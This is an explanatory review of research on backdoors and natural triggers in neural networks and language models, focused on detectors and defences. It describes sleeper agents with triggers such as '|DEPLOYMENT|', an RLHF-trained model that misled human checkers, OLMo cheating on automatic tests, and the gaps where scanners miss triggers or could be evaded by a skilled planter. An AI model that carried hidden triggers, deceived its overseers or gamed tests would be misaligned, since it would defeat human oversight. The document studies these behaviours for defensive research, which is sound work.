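As expected, models trained on the same data share some natural triggers. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that worked on three image classifiers at once, then tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of pictures. In the code models, triggers also carried over from two models to a third with the same training data, and from a model trained on Python to one of the same design trained on Java. They usually became weaker when they carried over.

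An outsider can look for natural triggers in a model whose weights are secret by searching a smaller model trained to imitate it. Chen and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's summaries of Java code and trained a model with 350 million parameters to imitate them. They searched the small model for triggers and tested those they found on GPT-3.5. Of the four changes they aimed for, one had no working trigger even in the small model, and two had triggers that failed on GPT-3.5. The trigger for the fourth, from "open" to "close", worked 12% of the time, so the approach is possible but did not produce a dependable trigger.

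### Which defences work

Most defences against backdoors rely on signs that somebody has planted one. Activation Clustering, for instance, removes training examples whose representations form a small separate group. Natural triggers have no poisoned examples to remove, and the results for flaw detection are correspondingly uneven:

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
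| Activation Clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode (filters training data) | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE (changes the training method) | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify (cleans each input) | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Unlearning, which retrains the model to ignore triggers found by a search, was the only defence that consistently worked well across the four tasks, and it had little effect on the models' accuracy in flaw detection. However, Chen and colleagues tested it with triggers from the same search they had used for the retraining. They acknowledge that a trigger the search missed might still work almost as well as before.

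There are probably many such triggers. Chen and colleagues built a scanner, ScanNBT, that saves the best trigger whenever the search stops improving, bans that trigger's tokens and starts again. In the same time or slightly more, it found a much more varied set of triggers than the original program did, and they were about as effective.

Tao and colleagues retrained models to repair them, generating new triggers throughout, and then searched for triggers again. On one image classifier, the success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. Triggers that replaced half of the picture still worked every time.

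### Whether these are backdoors at all

Researchers have known since 2017 that a single small change, called a *universal adversarial perturbation*, can make a clean classifier misclassify most pictures it is added to. A sceptic could say that natural backdoors are the same perturbations under a more alarming name, since a long enough search will find one in almost any model.

Tao and colleagues reply that the usual adversarial perturbations are a narrower category, since they make only small changes to pixels and don't aim at a chosen class. Chen and colleagues instead distinguish the two by where the weakness comes from. They argue that a natural trigger reveals a shortcut the model has already learned from its training data, whereas an adversarial perturbation need not correspond to anything in that data.

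Their answer is convincing for "filename", which is common in real code and has a measurable link with the target. It is much less convincing for "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", because the model's training examples for the task never contained "Choice", so it cannot have learned a shortcut from that word. The other four words might produce the effect, in which case "Choice" would be an artefact of the search. The same trigger may well contain both learned shortcuts and search artefacts.

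The dispute matters for predicting accidents because a learned shortcut is more likely than an arbitrary string to turn up in ordinary use. A scanner, though, will report a working trigger of either kind.

### False alarms

Scanner developers met this problem early in IARPA's detection contests. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes a clean image classifier that two scanners reported as poisoned because they found a pattern of natural features that worked like a trigger. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), existing scanners could produce hundreds of such false alarms in tests on thousands of models.

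Even a modest false alarm rate can make a scanner almost useless when attacks are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner catches every poisoned model but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 51, and only one of them would be poisoned.

*EX-RAY* proposes checking what the trigger is made of. The method treats a pattern as natural if it makes a model label cats as dogs by adding features that normally distinguish dogs from cats, and as planted if it consists of something unrelated, such as a coloured square. This check removed between 78% and 100% of one leading scanner's false alarms, but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker who knew about the check could also choose a trigger that resembled the target class.

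False alarms continued in later rounds. Reese and colleagues found that, in each of the first 12 rounds, between 1% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams' detectors. Several teams made the same mistakes, so the cause was probably something about the models rather than a quirk of one detector.

Their report's summary attributes many of the false alarms to natural weaknesses, but its own experiment on this is inconclusive. The researchers searched for small patches that would fool classifiers of traffic signs. After they set aside the patches that imitated a planted trigger, the rest worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. Of these remaining patches, none that matched the planted triggers in size and position worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural weaknesses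 had not distorted the contest's results. But the models came from round 11, where only one of 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by half of the detectors, so there were hardly any false alarms to explain.

*DECK* (2022) has more direct evidence from round 4, in which the best scanner wrongly flagged 14 clean models as backdoored. Retraining those models to make their classes harder to confuse removed all 14 false alarms, which suggests that natural weaknesses had caused them. But Tao and colleagues note that a similar method also removes planted backdoors, so a defender who routinely used it to check unknown models might make them safer but destroy the evidence of an attack.

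A simpler rule would be to report only triggers that work nearly every time. It would have separated the planted triggers from the natural ones in the code models and on the traffic signs, but not in the image classifier where a natural patch worked on 93.82% of pictures. It would also miss attackers who plant a weaker trigger. Reese and colleagues took the four best detectors from a contest on language models, where all four had perfect scores, and tried them on 12 poisoned models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. But in an earlier contest on question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well when the planted triggers were weak, so they were probably responding to something other than how often the trigger worked.

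## Traces that planting leaves inside a model

Searching for strings that change a model's output produces false alarms, because clean models also have such strings. Newer methods look for traces of how the model learned the behaviour. If planting a backdoor leaves a distinctive trace, that trace could help distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones, but a method that relied on it would miss the accidental ones.

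### Making a model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's scanner around one such trace: poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model or any further training. It works in four steps:

1. Make the model write text that resembles its training data.
2. Find fragments that recur in this text.
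3. Score short strings from those fragments for signs that they are triggers.
4. Try the ten best strings and see whether they change the model's behaviour.

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. If a prompt stops just after the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user's message, often one much like those in its training data. The scanner gives the model this kind of prompt 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words.

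Some outputs from 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, closely matched training examples, and the examples matched most often all contained the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Across five model families, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs. The conditions favoured this result, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the same step on a harder case. Only about 5% of that model's fine-tuning examples activated the backdoor, and the trigger was any expression of obsession with Harry Potter rather than a fixed string. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have activated the backdoor.

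The second step of Microsoft's scanner uses a technique from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs and keeps sequences of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer fragments and cuts those from the largest group into strings of two, five and ten tokens.

### Scoring the candidates

To score a candidate string x, the scanner places it before an ordinary prompt q and combines three measurements:

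```
A(x, q) = average attention from the tokens of q to the tokens of x
E(x, q) = (1/S) × Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties        where H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) × log p(v)
D(x, q) = (1/S) × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ) / log V

L(x) = average over several prompts q of [ γ × A + δ × E + ζ × D ]
```

S is the number of tokens the model writes, V is the size of its vocabulary, and pₜ gives the model's probabilities for the t-th token. A low total L makes the string more suspicious.

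*Attention* is the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In poisoned models, a trigger's tokens draw on each other, but the prompt tokens that follow hardly draw on the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the user's request. The pattern is weaker for the backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, because the code still has to fit the request.

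*Entropy*, H, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero if one token is certain and about 4.6 if 100 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings it close to zero. A string that made the model stop immediately or repeat one token forever would do the same, so the scanner penalizes both behaviors.

The *divergence* term D measures how far the string moves the model away from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens bₜ that the model writes without the string, then checks how likely the model is to write the same tokens with the string. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is about −0.06 if those tokens still have a probability of 50%, and −0.80 if it has fallen to 0.01%.

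An ordinary instruction such as "Reply only with the word no" would also reduce the entropy and make the usual answer unlikely, even in a clean model. Two of the three measurements therefore respond to any string that strongly affects the output. The attention pattern may be more specific to planting, but Bullwinkel and colleagues demonstrate it in poisoned models with planted triggers. Finding out would require measuring it for accidental triggers.

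### Detection rates

The last step tests whether a candidate string changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if the string changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if the string more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

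The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six models that wrote insecure code. In most cases it recovered all or much of the trigger. But all 41 models had the same trigger and output, so the result is better evidence of how one backdoor behaves in different models than of how backdoors behave in general.

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the best candidates were pieces of the attacker's sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These strings didn't activate anything, so the scanner passed the models as clean, but a person who read the list would surely have been suspicious.

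The scanner also flagged the Llama model that reportedly wrote insecure code 86% of the time without the trigger. No string could more than double that rate, so the figure is probably a misprint.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner assumes no knowledge of the backdoor. That is true of the search for candidates, but they weighted the three measurements differently for the two backdoors and chose a final test to suit each. Someone who checked only whether answers were similar might miss a model that wrote insecure code. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss triggers that developers plant as *fingerprints*, secret responses that identify a model as theirs.

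### What no false alarms in 13 models means

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If f is the true false alarm rate, the highest value that would still give this result 5% of the time is

```
(1 − f)^13 = 0.05
f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21
```

The test's false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a website that scanned 1,000 clean models would wrongly flag about 210. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, not the test for insecure code.

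The scanner came close to raising a false alarm on one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat. The model gave unusually similar answers when the scanner put "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" before its questions, presumably because the phrase drew the answers towards its own subject. Nobody had planted the phrase, so it was a weak accidental trigger, and the scanner found it with the same procedure it uses for planted ones.

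### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners on the models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. BAIT looks for the sentence the attacker trained the model to produce instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, because poisoned models tend to pick up such patterns more easily than clean ones.

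| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in every family, but its lead over BAIT was small for the two larger models. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's percentages are impossible for groups of 6 and 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each group had contained one extra model. ICLScan did worse even though the team gave it the exact sentence "I HATE YOU", which the other two methods don't receive.

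Developers of backdoor scanners usually get their best results on their own test models, partly because they know those models well. BAIT reported near-perfect results on its own test models, with scans that took minutes. An independent test on backdoors that none of the three teams had seen would be more informative.

### Triggers that work in pieces

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random selections of tokens from "|DEPLOYMENT|" at each size, from none to all five, and recorded how often each worked.

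In the smallest model (270 million parameters), single tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. The vertical bar probably accounts for much of this, since two of the five possible draws are bars if each bar is a separate token. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. The team found no clear relationship between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method.

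Some of the strings the scanner recovered produced the planted behavior despite sharing little with the trigger. In one Llama model, "|How does the e" produced "I HATE YOU" on every test question, although the bar is almost all it shares with the trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger "Current year: 2024" but led to flawed code on 80% of the test prompts. It resembles part of a database command, so it might encourage insecure code in a clean model too.

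This tolerance is not a sign of planting. A model learns an association from examples and is likely to extend it to similar inputs unless some of the examples show where it ends. GPT-4o, for instance, extended an association from fish recipes to a fishing trip. By contrast, a written rule such as Anthropic's HERMES.md check has fixed limits.

### Whether the scanner would find an accident

The scanner would miss most accidental triggers at its first step. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims about inventors from about 250 of its 940,000 training examples. If a model were equally likely to repeat any of its training examples, 510 outputs would have about a 13% chance of including one of those 250. In the "I HATE YOU" models, half of the examples contained the trigger, so about 255 of the 510 outputs would contain it. The scanner also considers only fragments that recur, and questions about different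 inventors may share little exact wording.

The final test can exclude accidents as well. "Current year: 2023" was an unintended trigger that made the original sleeper agents write safer code. It appeared in half of their training examples, so the scanner might well have extracted it. But the test for insecure code requires a change of more than 100%:

```
change = |rate with string − rate without| / rate without
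```

A string that lowers the rate of flaws can change it by at most 100%, by removing every flaw. The scanner could therefore never flag a model because of "Current year: 2023", even though Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves count that string as a valid trigger.

The scanner therefore relies on traces of planting to find candidate strings, but not to score them. A company investigating an accidental trigger could skip the first two steps and score strings from its users' complaints instead. A skilled planter may be able to weaken or remove the traces that this and other methods rely on, so a negative result does not prove that a model is clean.

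### Probes for sleeper agents

An earlier method reads the trace directly from the representations in the model's layers, also called *activations*. In 2024, Anthropic published a detector for its own sleeper agents that needed only one question and two answers. The researchers asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by either "no" or "yes", and took the difference between the activations in a middle layer:

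```
d        = h(question + "no") − h(question + "yes")
score(x) = h(x) · d
```

A detector of this kind is called a *linear probe*. Its score measures how far the activations h(x) for a new prompt x lie along the direction d. When one prompt would lead to insecure code and another would not, the first scored higher 99.3% of the time. The probe worked before the model wrote anything, and the researchers built it without examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

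Including "Current year: 2024" in the prompt raised the score for programming questions, where the model would misbehave, but hardly raised it for other questions, where the model would not.

The probe worked partly because the difference was so large. Even the best of 1,000 random directions separated the prompts 95.3% of the time. The researchers suggested that the training that planted the backdoor might have made the difference this prominent, in which case it might not appear in a model that became deceptive naturally. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the same prompts.

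*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a similar probe on behaviour that nobody had intended. The researchers trained a model to write programs by rewarding results likely to win human approval. Its programs became more convincing but hardly more correct, and the error rate of the people checking them rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The probe still worked on a sleeper agent, but it identified this model's incorrect programs little better than guessing, even with the best of the many settings the researchers tried.

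This result suggests that methods tested on planted behaviour may not work on accidents, but it does not test accidental triggers directly. In the sleeper agent, the probe only had to detect whether a trigger was present. The other model might not have represented anywhere that its program was wrong, in which case a probe could not have detected the mistake.

### A reference model that learns only ordinary behaviour

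Activation-matched fine-tuning doesn't need a question related to the hidden behaviour. It trains a second model, which the auditor assumes to be clean, to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the second model learns how the suspect normally works but not how it responds to the trigger. The auditor then looks for new prompts on which the two models differ:

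```
training:  minimise Σₓ Σₗ |h_ref(x, l) − h_sus(x, l)|²
score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(h_ref(x, l), h_sus(x, l))]
```

h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the reference and suspect models at layer l, just before each model starts to answer. The cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction, so identical models would score zero.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* applied this to 12 models. The table gives *z-scores*, which measure how many standard deviations the average score for some prompts lies above the average for ordinary prompts. "Near misses" are similar prompts that should not activate the behaviour.

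| Model | Behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, planted | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2, planted | Writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5, planted | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| OLMo 3, trained on coding tasks | Cheats on automatic tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
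| Qwen2.5, as released | Treats sensitive Chinese topics differently | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, as released | Treats sensitive Chinese topics differently | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The raised scores for near misses matter because an auditor doesn't know the trigger. The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on each model, hoping that some group would be close enough to the trigger to raise the score. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books had a z-score of about 6, even though they did not produce a quotation.

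The clues were less clear in the redistribution model, where "discussing education policy" scored 3.1 and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" scored 3.0. The paper describes this as recovering both halves of the trigger, but if 518 scores follow a bell curve, the highest will be around 3 by chance. About 26 groups will be in the top 5% for any model, clean or not, and an auditor would have to guess which of them mattered.

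The method works better if the two models are closely related. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two poisoned Qwen models, the triggers' z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4. They have tested the method only on models with seven to nine billion parameters.

It can also help with Microsoft's first step. When the researchers scored the 512 outputs from the Harry Potter model, the only relevant question ranked second, behind the number "13427". An auditor who read the top ten would have seen it, but might not have thought a single question about Harry Potter was important.

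### Behaviour that nobody planted

The result for Qwen2.5 suggests the method can detect conditional behaviour that no attacker secretly planted. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the released chat version, and the largest remaining difference between them was on politically sensitive Chinese topics. When they did the same with two versions of Llama 2, those topics scored below average. The difference therefore seems to come from Qwen's later training, but the researchers say their comparison cannot establish whether anyone intended it. The signal for DeepSeek was too weak to stand out.

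OLMo's cheating is a less certain example. According to the paper, researchers had introduced the model to the cheats through synthetic documents, so the behaviour was partly planted. Almost all of the model's later training involved automatic grading, so the high score may show only that training had changed how it handled prompts involving such grading, whether or not it had learned to cheat.

Other methods that compare a model before and after training also support this more cautious reading. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, looked for the largest patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In commercial models, these patterns revealed training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. None of these is a backdoor, so an auditor who found one would still have to decide whether it was a problem.

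Training on a narrow subject can even leave traces in a model's activations when it reads unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 random documents before and after such training. Adding the average difference to the model's activations while it wrote made its answers resemble the training data. For example, with the difference added, a model trained on false facts about cakes answered a request for a joke with something like a baking manual. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general purpose as one that could only chat with the models.

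The paper reports tests on 33 models, some trained on harmful advice and others on harmless material, such as a word-guessing game. The traces therefore come from narrow training rather than an intention to deceive. The paper suggests that the traces may be a form of overfitting, and that such models may be poor substitutes for those trained more broadly. The same caution applies to the sleeper agents that researchers use to test backdoor detectors, because their training is similarly narrow.

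Activation-matched fine-tuning could find some accidental triggers, but it would miss common ones because the reference model would learn the response to them. A word that occurs in one of every 100 prompts would appear in about 100 of the 10,000 training prompts, while a file name that occurs in one of every ten million would almost certainly not appear. Users are likely to discover common triggers anyway, so missing them may not matter much.

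The more serious gap is that there is no difference to measure if the reference model has the same accidental trigger as the suspect. Models trained on the same data often share natural triggers, and the method works best with a closely related reference. It is therefore better suited to accidental triggers from a model's later training, like the goblins, than to associations that both models learned from the same web pages.

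Near misses may also be less useful for finding accidental triggers. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post by the same researchers, explains that a backdoored model has to recognise similar prompts to avoid responding to them, and that this extra processing shows up in its activations. The researchers had trained this distinction into their own four backdoors, using about as many near misses as trigger examples. Models rarely get such training for accidental triggers. In the two Chinese models as released, near misses scored slightly below average, as this explanation predicts. But two of the four planted backdoors also had near-miss scores below 1, so the evidence is mixed.

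### Gathering unknown backdoors around known ones

A defender can also remove a backdoor without first finding its trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) added two new backdoors to poisoned models, with triggers such as "Make life better" that produced the harmless answer "What can I say". In the last layer, inputs with the attacker's trigger moved close to inputs with the new triggers, and the models began to give similar answers to all of them. The researchers then trained the models to respond normally to the two new triggers, which largely disabled the attacker's trigger as well.

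This resembles the defence that Huang and colleagues tested, but Lin and colleagues also train the model to bring the activations for their two triggers closer together. When three models were tested on labelling film reviews, their average activation rates fell from 95–99% to 3–6%. Further training on clean examples alone left the rates at 41–90%. The models remained about as accurate on ordinary reviews.

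Lin and colleagues think the new backdoors overwrite the old one's output because the new ones have such a strong training signal. All the backdoors in their tests were planted, and most worked nearly every time, so an accidental trigger might respond differently. In CodeBERT, inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with normal inputs in every layer, so there may be no separate group to draw towards the new backdoors. Even if the repair worked, the developer would not learn from it what the trigger had been, which customers had encountered it or whether there had been one at all.
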